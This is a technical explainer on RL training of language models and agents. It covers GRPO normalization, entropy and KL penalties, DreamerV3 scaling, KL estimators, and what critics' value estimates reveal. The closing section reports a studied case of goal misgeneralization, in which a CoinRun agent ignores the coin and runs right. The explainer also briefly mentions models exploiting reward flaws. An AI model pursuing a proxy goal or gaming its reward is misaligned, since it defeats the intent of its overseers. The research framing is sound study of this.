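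This interpretation doesn't extend to graded rewards. With responses worth 0, 0.5 or 1, a policy can have an average reward of 0.5 by always giving the middle response or by giving the other two equally often. The standard deviation σ is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it isn't a function of the mean reward μ. The update $\nabla\mu/\sigma$ then generally fails the cross-derivative test, which means it is not the gradient of any function, although it still points in a direction that increases μ for each prompt.

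### Group size weakens the effect

Real groups often contain 8 or 16 responses, and with so few the arcsine objective is only an approximation. Davis and Recht found the exact objective for binary rewards and any group size $G$. Its slope is

$$h_G'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\varphi_s\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of correct responses among the other $G-1$, and $\varphi_s$ is a response's advantage if it is correct minus its advantage if it is incorrect. The slope is always positive, so with right-or-wrong rewards, small groups can't reverse the preference between two responses to the same prompt, as small minibatches did with the rare reward of 20.

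In groups of two, $\varphi_s$ is the same for every $s$, so GRPO's objective is just $p$. The same is true for groups of three, up to a constant factor. Every mixed group of two or three has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it can't favor one prompt over another. The preference for extreme prompts first appears in groups of four and grows from there:

| Group size | Gain from 0.02 → 0.08 | Gain from 0.50 → 0.60 |
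|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| 16 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| Very large | 0.290 | 0.201 |

With groups of 8, GRPO still ranks the two improvements in the same order as the success probability. With groups of 16 they are almost tied, and the order clearly reverses only in larger groups. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to $p$.

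Bay and Yearick derive the same weakening from the gradient's side. For a prompt with one parameter, they find that the average gradient in a group of $G$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8G\,p(1-p)}\right).$$

The correction is largest for very hard and very easy prompts, which the arcsine objective favors. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, the approximation gives 67 percent of the large-group gradient, while the exact figure is 54 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take a group of 69 at $p = 0.05$, compared with 11 at $p = 0.5$.

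The main cause is that in many groups the responses are all correct or all incorrect, so every advantage is zero. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66 percent at $p = 0.05$ with $G = 8$ responses.

Bay and Yearick measured this effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. They treated every problem as having its own parameter and measured how much of the total gradient comes from problems with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9 to 24.7 percent in very large groups. With groups of eight, it rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, and 44 percent of groups produce no gradient.

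Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its actor maximizes $p$. Bay and Yearick compared the two methods in a small simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps on every prompt, because the standard deviation of a binary reward can't exceed 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles a prompt's gradient. The prompts in this simulation also didn't share parameters, so training on one couldn't affect another, and both methods were approaching a success rate of 1.

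Discarding groups in which every response gets the same reward, as DAPO does, has little effect on the objective because those groups contributed nothing anyway. If the code replaces them with groups from other randomly chosen prompts, every prompt's average contribution grows by the same factor. Resampling the same prompt until it gives a group with mixed rewards would change the objective, because it would roughly triple the contribution of a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 and barely change that of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5.

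### Is the division a better step size?

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way to choose a step length for each prompt. They consider a softmax policy with linear features and one correct answer per prompt, and prove that the curvature of each prompt's success probability $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The objective therefore curves less when $p$ is near 0 or 1, which lets gradient ascent take longer steps on those prompts. The curvature may rise as the policy moves, so the bound that holds over a whole step is instead proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is what GRPO divides by.

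Under these conditions, the paper proves a better convergence bound for GRPO than for the same method without division, provided the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4. In one of the paper's training runs, with a 7-billion-parameter model, this average was about 0.19 over the whole run. The bounds limit how slowly each method can learn, so a better bound doesn't guarantee faster learning.

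The proof for ordinary GRPO also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, meaning that learning one prompt neither helps nor hurts another. With no trade-offs between prompts, the arcsine objective has the same maximum as average success, so dividing by the standard deviation can speed up learning without changing the goal. When prompts compete, the division also determines which ones take priority. Ge and colleagues found that gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training on grade-school math problems, but became more coupled as training went on.

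In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned better with a separate divisor for each prompt than with one divisor for the batch or with none. By step 300, it led the version without division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the lead later narrowed. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems, the three versions ranked in the same order on a separate competition test, but this was a single run. When the larger model trained on a set it could already mostly solve, the three versions finished within one standard deviation of each other across three runs.

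One of their methods, IS-GRPO, keeps the longer steps without the change in objective. It picks each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then divides the prompt's gradient by $2\sigma_i$. The average update is

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla p_i}{2\sigma_i} = \frac{1}{2\sum_j\sigma_j}\sum_i\nabla p_i.$$

The standard deviations cancel, so the average update points in the direction that raises average success fastest. On the mostly solved set, IS-GRPO slightly outperformed the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, while ordinary GRPO did not. This may be because IS-GRPO rarely picks problems that the model always solves. The results suggest that training can benefit from the standard deviation without giving extreme prompts extra weight in the objective.

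Hu and colleagues object to the division for a different reason. They argue that it breaks the mirror learning guarantee that PPO's return never falls, because the clipped surrogate no longer equals the ordinary one minus a nonnegative penalty. But the guarantee assumes that the policy can be chosen freely in every state. Dividing one prompt's surrogate by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so under that assumption each update is the same with or without the division. The return therefore still never falls, even though the guarantee can't be written in that form. The division does cause difficulty when prompts share parameters, but the original guarantee doesn't apply then either.

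### Rewards that depend on the group

Normalization can change the outcome for a single prompt when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. Some methods use such rewards to keep a language model's answers varied. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that subtracting the group mean already changes the objective in this setting. A response that differs from the others earns a diversity bonus, but it also raises the others' bonuses and so raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. In a group of $K$ responses, the bonus for differing from another response keeps only

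$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of its proper weight, which is zero for pairs and one third for groups of four.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second change. Gao and colleagues tested it on a problem with four possible answers, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of other responses that differ. They calculated where the policy would settle and then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to check the results for groups of four and eight. The probability of the best answer was:

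| Group size | Mean subtraction only | With division, calculated | With division, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | – |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the final probability by 0.19 in groups of four but makes almost no difference in groups of six. The shift occurs because the standard deviation now depends on which answers a group contains, so dividing by it gives some combinations more influence than others, even though the prompt is always the same.

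The policy that maximizes the full group reward would give the best answer a probability of 0.54, so the division happens to bring the policy closer to that optimum in groups of four and eight. The division moved the model further from its goal when Gao and colleagues trained it to reproduce the spread of people's answers to survey questions. With groups of four, the squared error was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it, compared with 0.197 for the untrained model.

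## What happens when normalized advantages meet an entropy or KL term?

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation σ also changes how much return the actor gives up for randomness. Most PPO code divides only the advantages and leaves the entropy bonus with its coefficient $c$, so the average update on the first gradient step is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi\big] + c\,\nabla H \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi\big] + c\,\sigma\,\nabla H\Big).$$

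The factor in front changes only the length of the step. The brackets contain the usual update for an entropy bonus, with an *effective temperature* of $c\sigma$. This temperature drifts during training even though $c$ is fixed, because $\sigma$ depends on the policy, the critic and the rewards found so far. With $c = 0.01$, it is 0.05 when $\sigma$ is 5 and 0.001 when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

Normalization helpfully keeps the trade-off between reward and entropy the same whether a game counts its score in points or in thousands of points. If the temperature must stay fixed, the code can divide the entropy bonus by the same σ used to normalize the advantages.

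### Two actions without noise

A problem with one state and two actions shows how far the drift can go. The derivation is not from a published paper, although *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the same equation for a KL penalty.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by Δ. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action, and let the policy's parameter be the log-odds $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $L$ is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, and the slope of the entropy is $-L\,p(1-p)$. With raw advantages and an entropy coefficient $c$, the reward and entropy terms of the gradient cancel at $L = \Delta/c$. For Δ = 1 and $c$ = 0.5, the log-odds settle at 2, which is a probability of 0.88.

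In a large batch with exact advantages, $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it removes Δ, and the average update becomes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} - c\,L\,p(1-p).$$

This is zero when

$$L = \frac{1}{c\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{2}{c}\cosh\frac{L}{2}.$$

The right-hand side grows exponentially with $L$, so the equation has no solution when $c$ is below about 1.51. The policy then keeps moving toward certainty, whether the better action is worth 0.001 or 1,000 more.

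When the policy is nearly certain, the entropy gained by giving up a little probability is proportional to $L$, which rises slowly, from 4.6 at $p$ = 0.99 to 9.2 at $p$ = 0.9999. The raw reward lost is always Δ per unit of probability, so the entropy bonus eventually outweighs it. The normalized reward lost per unit is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which rises from 10 to 100 between the same two points, so the entropy bonus offsets a smaller share of that loss as the policy becomes more certain.

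A coefficient $c$ above 1.51 gives two balance points. At $c$ = 2, they are $p$ = 0.76 and $p$ = 0.986. A policy that starts at $p$ = 0.5 settles at 0.76, but one that starts above 0.986 still converges to $p$ = 1.

In a finite batch, the better action may be the only one sampled. All advantages are then equal, normalization turns them into zeros, and only the entropy bonus contributes to the update. With batches of eight and $c$ = 0.5, the average update is therefore zero when the probability of the better action is about 0.995. With batches of 256, that probability is so close to 1 that the policy is effectively deterministic.

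### Noise has the opposite effect

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to both rewards, while keeping Δ = 1 and $c$ = 0.5, raises the standard deviation of the advantages to $\sqrt{4 + p(1-p)}$, or about 2.05, and the effective temperature to 1.02. The policy stops near $p$ = 0.73, compared with 0.88 without noise or normalization. The actor therefore picks the worse action more often, even though the noise doesn't change the average value of either action.

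Noise elsewhere in the batch has the same effect. Suppose half of a batch comes from the junction, where turning right is worth 0.8 more, and half from a room where returns have a standard deviation of 10 from luck alone. With raw advantages and $c$ = 0.1, the robot would turn right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Normalizing the whole batch raises the effective temperature to 0.71, and the probability of turning right falls to 76 percent.

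### DreamerV3's scaling by the range of returns

The DreamerV3 agent learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences of steps. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) wanted a single entropy coefficient to work on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. They wanted the agent to explore more when rewards are sparse and less when they are frequent or close by, regardless of the units of reward.

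Advantage normalization removes the reward's units, but it also removes information about whether the agent can reach any reward. Before the agent has found a reward, its advantages consist mostly of errors in its value predictions. Normalization enlarges these errors until they outweigh the entropy bonus, and exploration can stall.

DreamerV3 instead divides the actor's advantages by

$$\max(1, S),$$

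where $S$ is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch. Percentiles keep a few unusually good or bad episodes from shrinking everything else. The floor of 1 means that the code scales large returns down but never scales small ones up. The entropy coefficient is fixed at 0.0003, and the critic learns from the unscaled returns.

The effective temperature is then 0.0003 × max(1, $S$), so it still drifts but can't fall below 0.0003. Suppose no reward has been found and critic errors make one of two equal actions look better by 0.0001. In the two-action problem, DreamerV3's actor would choose that action 58 percent of the time, while an actor with normalized advantages and the same coefficient would choose it almost every time.

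When returns vary widely, the entropy bonus affects only the choice between actions of nearly equal value. An action that is better by 0.0006 of the return range reaches a probability of 0.88, and a larger difference raises that probability further.

Hafner and colleagues also considered dividing by the standard deviation of rewards or returns, which can be close to zero when rewards are sparse. Another option they considered was holding the average entropy at a target, as SAC's automatic tuning does. This was robust but explored slowly with sparse rewards and reached lower final performance with dense ones. They found no settings for either method that were stable across domains.

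The DreamerV3 paper tested the algorithm's stabilizing techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. All of them helped on average, and the most important was a KL term used to train the world model, followed by return scaling and a different way of predicting rewards and values. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

### Does the scaling help PPO?

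In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added several of these techniques to PPO and tested them on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. They divided the advantages by DreamerV3's return range whenever it exceeded 1 and left the critic's targets unscaled. The running average of that range had to change more slowly than in DreamerV3, because fast updates sometimes made returns drop to zero on the control tasks.

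Added on its own, percentile scaling slightly improved the Atari results without reward clipping and slightly hurt them when rewards were clipped to between −1 and 1. Removing it from the full set of techniques seemed to hurt performance on the control tasks but not on Atari. Compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm produced the largest gain, greatly improving performance on Atari without reward clipping.

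These results are weak evidence about DreamerV3's approach to entropy. Sullivan and colleagues found that percentile scaling worked best with PPO's usual advantage normalization. But this normalization cancels any common scale factor, including the percentile scale and its floor. A fair test would turn off normalization and retune the entropy coefficient.

### The entropy bonus keeps acting after clipping

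PPO doesn't clip the entropy bonus, so the bonus still affects the policy in a state after clipping has removed a sample's return gradient.

Suppose the policy at the junction starts by turning right with probability 0.25, and ε = 0.2. Once that probability passes 0.40, the batch provides no more return gradient, but the entropy bonus keeps pushing the probability toward 0.50. With enough gradient steps, the actor can move well beyond where clipping alone would have left it. If the probability starts at 0.75, the return gradient is zero above 0.90, and the entropy bonus pulls the policy back.

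This changes how far the actor moves on each batch, but it doesn't shift the balance points calculated above, which depend only on the first gradient step of each batch. The imbalance is also unrelated to rewards, unlike the entropy drift that clipping itself causes.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Training a language model with reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training. The intended objective is

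$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where β sets the price of moving away. The penalty helps to preserve fluent language and existing abilities, and it discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. With a uniform reference, it is again an entropy bonus up to a constant.

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Subtracting the penalty from the reward makes it part of the critic's target. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, answers correctly 80 percent of the time, and has an average KL divergence of 2 over a whole response. With β = 0.05 and no discounting, an accurate critic predicts 0.8 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.7 at the start of the response. If the penalty were in the loss instead, the critic would predict 0.8.

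The effect of normalization also depends on where the penalty is placed. If the penalty is in the reward, normalization divides the reward and the penalty by the same σ, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward remains β. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, normalization divides only the advantages by σ, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward becomes βσ.

Vojnovic and Yun describe βσ as GRPO's effective regularization constant. For a right-or-wrong reward and large groups, σ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 0.5 at $p$ = 0.5 to about 0.1 at $p$ = 0.99. The penalty is therefore weakest for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

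They also worked out where GRPO settles when a question has two possible answers, ignoring clipping. In large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2},$$

provided the reference policy gives it any probability at all. The size of the reward difference has no effect. At β = 0.04, a default in one widely used library when they wrote, the bound is 0.998.

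If an answer is better by only 0.01 and has a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy, maximizing the intended objective would raise its probability to 0.125, while GRPO would raise it to 0.999.

### Two estimates of the same penalty

Computing the KL divergence over all possible responses is impractical, so code estimates it from the sampled tokens. Two common estimates for one token, with $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, are

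$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

Both average to the KL divergence when the current policy generated the tokens. $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. Their gradients can nevertheless be wrong, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed for both placements:

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
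| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Follows the reversed KL divergence for each token | Stable, weaker results |

With $k_1$ in the loss, automatic differentiation gives $\nabla\log\pi$ for each sampled token. This gradient averages to zero, so the term adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference.

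The gradient of $k_3$ in the reward has a more serious problem. For a single token, it is the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability. If the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, this expression is 0.37 − 0.51 = −0.14. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is −0.98. The intended penalty therefore rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, which probably contributes to the collapse.

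With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient instead follows $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows very quickly when the policy stops using a token that the reference uses. This is why Vojnovic and Yun's formula for ordinary GRPO always gives a probability below 1 when the reference gives both answers some probability. When they replaced the penalty with the exact $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a small β let the policy put all its probability on one answer, as in the two-action problem. The biased gradient in ordinary GRPO therefore prevents this effect of dividing by σ.

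Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the exact penalty for right-or-wrong rewards, assuming that each round of training fully maximizes its objective without clipping. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy's success rate. The log-odds of success after round $n$ are

$$L_n = \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}},$$

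where ε here is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a reference success rate of 0.1 and β = 1, the rounds settle at a success rate of 0.45. Without the division by σ, the answer would be 0.23.

Mroueh proved that a balance point exists when ε is positive and that its success rate is always above the reference's. The penalty can still have little effect. With β = 0.5, ε = 0.00001 and a reference that succeeds half the time, the success rate at the balance point has log-odds of about 632.

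### Are the placements interchangeable under group normalization?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, proved that they are not. For a response with reward $R$ and total log-ratio $D$, let $K$ be the average of $D$, which is the KL divergence for the prompt. Subtracting $\beta D$ from the reward before normalization gives an average update of

$$\frac{\nabla p - \beta\nabla K}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = p(1-p) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,D) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D).$$

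Subtracting the penalty after normalization gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - \beta\nabla K.$$

No single change to β makes the two updates equal, because the divisors vary between prompts. Yao and colleagues take the second as correct and describe the first as a distortion, since the second keeps GRPO's arcsine objective and subtracts an unscaled penalty from it. But if the goal is to maximize success rate minus β times the KL divergence, only the first weights the penalty correctly against success rate on each prompt.

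The KL penalty in GRPO's loss also omits the part of $\nabla K$ that comes from an early token's effect on later penalties, just as A3C's entropy bonus omits an action's effect on later entropy. The penalty also isn't multiplied by the probability ratio, so it becomes a less accurate estimate as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards, then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This penalizes each token for later departures too. Because the penalty is part of the advantage, the code also multiplies it by the probability ratio and clips it. FRPO still doesn't divide the penalty by σ, so the penalty's weight in units of reward keeps changing with σ.

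### Why the experiments disagree

Shah and colleagues got their best results with the penalty in the reward. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on math problems. At β = 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss improved the Qwen model's scores by an average of 6 percent on math tests and 19 percent on science tests outside its training data. The Llama model's scores improved by 16 percent on the math tests and 4 percent on the science tests. These percentages are relative to the scores with $k_3$ in the loss.

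The same two versions stayed stable when the model learned from responses generated several updates earlier, but training without a KL penalty became unstable. The version with the penalty in the reward again scored higher.

Yao and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the reward made GRPO collapse at all three model sizes they tested. The averages below cover six math benchmarks and count a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

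| KL penalty | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| In the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| In the reward, before normalization | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

Group normalization is the most likely reason for the difference. Shah and colleagues compared each response with the average of the others in its group in one set of experiments and used Dr. GRPO in another. Neither method divides by the standard deviation.

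GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause trouble when every response in a group earns the same reward. The responses then differ only in $\beta D$, and dividing by its standard deviation cancels $\beta$. Even a tiny penalty therefore produces advantages of ordinary size, based on noisy differences in how likely the responses are under the two policies. Yao and colleagues used groups of five, so on a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, all five responses would earn the same reward 59 percent of the time.

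They also attribute the collapse to penalizing the whole response, which gives all of its tokens the same advantage. But $k_1$ in the reward does this in Shah and colleagues' formula too, and their training was stable. Nobody has yet tested the two placements with and without the division in otherwise identical runs.

FRPO's benefit is also uncertain. It led clearly on the largest model, but on the 4-billion-parameter model it scored below the ordinary penalty in the loss, with gaps of 5 and 9 points on two sets of competition problems. Yao and colleagues calculated their standard deviations by resampling the models' answers, so these don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

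## What does a value estimate still reveal about what the policy pursues?

A value estimate forecasts how well the current policy will do, measured by whatever quantity the critic learned to predict. Someone who inspects a trained agent's value head can learn which situations usually lead to reward. But the estimate doesn't show which action the policy prefers, and it may include entropy or penalties that aren't part of the task. What to correct for depends on the training recipe:

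| Recipe | What the value estimates | What else the actor's loss favors | What to correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an entropy bonus | Task return | Randomness in each state | Any rescaling of rewards |
| PPO with a KL penalty in the reward | Task return minus β times the expected log-ratios still to come | Nothing, unless there is an entropy bonus too | Add the expected penalty back |
| SAC | Task return plus τ times entropy from the next step on | Randomness in the current state | Subtract the entropy part |
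| SAC without critic entropy | Task return of the random policy | Randomness in the current state | Nothing, but a deterministic version may earn more |

Clipping and advantage normalization don't change what the value estimates, so there is nothing to subtract for them.

For language models, details of the PPO code can also change what the value means. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) lists several. Some code rescales each batch's rewards to a standard deviation of 1 before computing returns, and because the scaling factor differs between batches, the value no longer has fixed units. Other code adjusts β during training, and the final setting is often not recorded.

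Some code also replaces negative log-ratios with zero, which makes the average penalty larger than the KL divergence. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37, but the average penalty is 0.53. Adding back β × 0.37 would leave the estimate of task return too low.

### Why a state value doesn't rank actions

An accurate value of 1.2 at the junction could describe a robot that makes the better turn one time in four. It could equally describe a junction where both turns are worth 1.2 and the choice makes no difference. Ranking the actions requires the reward for each one and the value of the state it leads to:

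$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

At the original junction, this gives 1 for turning left and 1.8 for turning right. The calculation needs a simulator or some other way to determine where each action leads. This is easy for a language model, because the next state is the existing text plus the chosen token. If the reward includes a KL penalty, the penalty for that token belongs in $r$.

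Value estimates are least reliable for unusual actions, because the critic has seen few of the states they lead to. *VinePPO* (2024) sampled five possible next steps in a solution and tested whether the best one received the highest value. Values averaged from sampled continuations identified the best step more reliably than PPO's value network did.

### Do the policy's preferences match the action values?

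If training with entropy has settled and the policy can represent a softmax, the log-odds between two actions should equal the difference in their values divided by the temperature:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\tau}.$$

The action values are ordinary ones with an entropy bonus and soft ones in SAC. In PPO with normalized advantages, τ is the effective temperature. When the reward includes a KL penalty, β replaces τ, and the left side of the equation becomes the change in log-odds from the reference policy. The action values then include the penalties for later actions but not for the current one.

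With τ = 0.36, the predicted log-odds of turning right at the junction are 0.8/0.36 = 2.2, so the robot should turn right about nine times in ten. If it turned right only three times in four, the log-odds would be 1.1. In that case, its training might be unfinished, its critic might overstate the difference in value between the turns, or the real temperature might be 0.73.

Comparing many states can help distinguish these explanations, which is impossible from one state alone. If a plot of log-odds against value differences is a straight line through the origin with the wrong slope, the assumed temperature is probably wrong. Wide scatter suggests critic errors, unfinished training or a network that can't fit every state at once.

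The check works poorly when the temperature is very small. At τ = 0.01, the junction's predicted log-odds are 80, which no realistic amount of training would reach. Only actions whose values differ by a few hundredths give a usable comparison. SAC's Gaussian policies cause a different problem, because they can't match a softmax with two separate peaks even after training has converged.

A good match shows that the actor has adapted to its critic, but not that the critic is right, because the actor learned from the critic's estimates and would have learned any mistakes in them too.

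### Removing entropy from a soft value

We can recover the task return from a soft value by running the policy from the state many times, recording its entropy at each step, and subtracting τ times the average discounted sum of these entropies. For a soft action value, the sum leaves out the current step's entropy. With γ = 0.99 and steady entropy, runs of 500 steps capture more than 99 percent of the sum. A separate entropy critic, such as the one MacGlashan and colleagues trained, makes the runs unnecessary if it is accurate.

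Subtracting the entropy bonus from a soft value can give the wrong task return when the temperature is tuned automatically. The agent that earns 0.1 per step and always chooses evenly between two actions has a soft value of 23.9 at τ = 0.2, of which 13.9 is the entropy bonus. If the temperature has just fallen to 0.1 but the critic's estimate still reflects 0.2, subtracting the bonus computed at 0.1 leaves 17, although the task return is still 10. Freezing the policy and temperature and training the critic further before the check would avoid this error.

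A value estimate approximates the return that the current policy earns, which already reflects any reward the policy loses by acting randomly. We can't infer from it how the agent would behave if it had trained without an entropy bonus.

### Comparing predictions with measured returns

The most direct check of a critic is to start from a chosen state, run the same policy many times and average the results. It helps to measure two averages: the task return, $M_{\text{task}}$, and the full quantity the critic was meant to predict, $M_{\text{target}}$, with any entropy or penalties included. The gap between the value estimate and the task return then splits into two parts:

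$$V - M_{\text{task}} = \underbrace{(V - M_{\text{target}})}_{\text{critic error}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{target}} - M_{\text{task}})}_{\text{entropy or penalty}}.$$

Suppose a language model answers correctly 80 percent of the time and incurs an average KL penalty of 0.10, while its critic predicts 0.78. The critic's target subtracts this penalty and averages 0.70, so the prediction is 0.08 too high. Compared with the success rate alone, the prediction would seem only 0.02 too low.

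These measurements need many runs. *VinePPO* computed its reference values from 256 continuations per reasoning step and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. When the true success rate is 0.5, the measured average would miss it by more than 0.05 about 11 percent of the time by chance, so even a perfect critic would sometimes be marked wrong. The accuracy of PPO's value network rose from a low level to about 65 percent, compared with 70 to 90 percent for the method that estimates values by sampling.

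The runs must also use the same policy and sampling settings as training, because a deterministic version of the policy may earn a different return. Even a perfect match between estimated and measured returns doesn't show why the policy behaves as it does.

### When explained variance misleads

Training code often reports a cheaper measure of critic quality, the explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)},$$

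where $\hat V$ is the critic target. A score near 1 means that the critic closely follows its targets, up to a constant. A critic that overestimated every state by 0.3 would get the same score as one without that error.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* shows that the score can also approach 1 when the critic predicts real outcomes poorly. The cause is bootstrapping. With λ = 0.99 and a single reward at the end of a response, the target is a weighted average of the critic's own earlier predictions for later tokens and the final reward. For a token 500 steps from the end, the reward's weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the critic is trained mostly to match its own predictions.

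In the paper's test on 1,460 math problems, explained variance quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. Qi, Zhou and Lee then trained the critic on the final reward alone, still using λ = 0.99 for the actor's advantages. Rewards became more stable and rose faster, and explained variance settled at a more believable level.

Even a perfect critic's explained variance, measured against real outcomes, is usually below 1 because some of the outcome is luck. If half the states have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the highest possible explained variance is 0.64.

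In the same paper, some critics were given the reference answer, but the policy was not. This doesn't change the correct values, because the prompt determines the answer. However, a critic with the answer may detect a mistake that the policy can't, so its estimates are poor evidence of what the policy has learned to detect.

### What value heads show in games

Published comparisons support interpreting value heads for some purposes. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a PPO agent for CoinRun, a game where the only reward is for reaching a coin at the end of each level. They interpreted the value as a time-discounted probability of success. With their discount factor of 0.999 per step, a value of 0.95 could mean a 95 percent chance of immediate success or certain success in about 50 steps.

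"Understanding RL Vision" traced a CoinRun agent's value estimates back to features in a hidden layer and found some that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. It then tested whether these features affected behavior by editing the network to ignore the buzzsaw feature. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures changed little. The policy therefore used the buzzsaw feature found through the value estimates, although it had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

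The value estimate could also be wrong without affecting behavior. A yellow-brown background shape that looked like a coin raised the estimate from 95 to 98 percent for one step, but the agent's behavior did not change.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger disagreement in the same game. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic also gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible.

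The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. That peak alone could suggest that the policy aimed for the wall. Nothing in training had distinguished reaching the wall from moving right, and the actor and critic generalized differently.

Their PPO settings included an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a clipping range of 0.2. They didn't vary either one to see whether it caused the disagreement. An entropy bonus seems an unlikely cause, because it would make the agent's movements more random rather than send it to the right every time.

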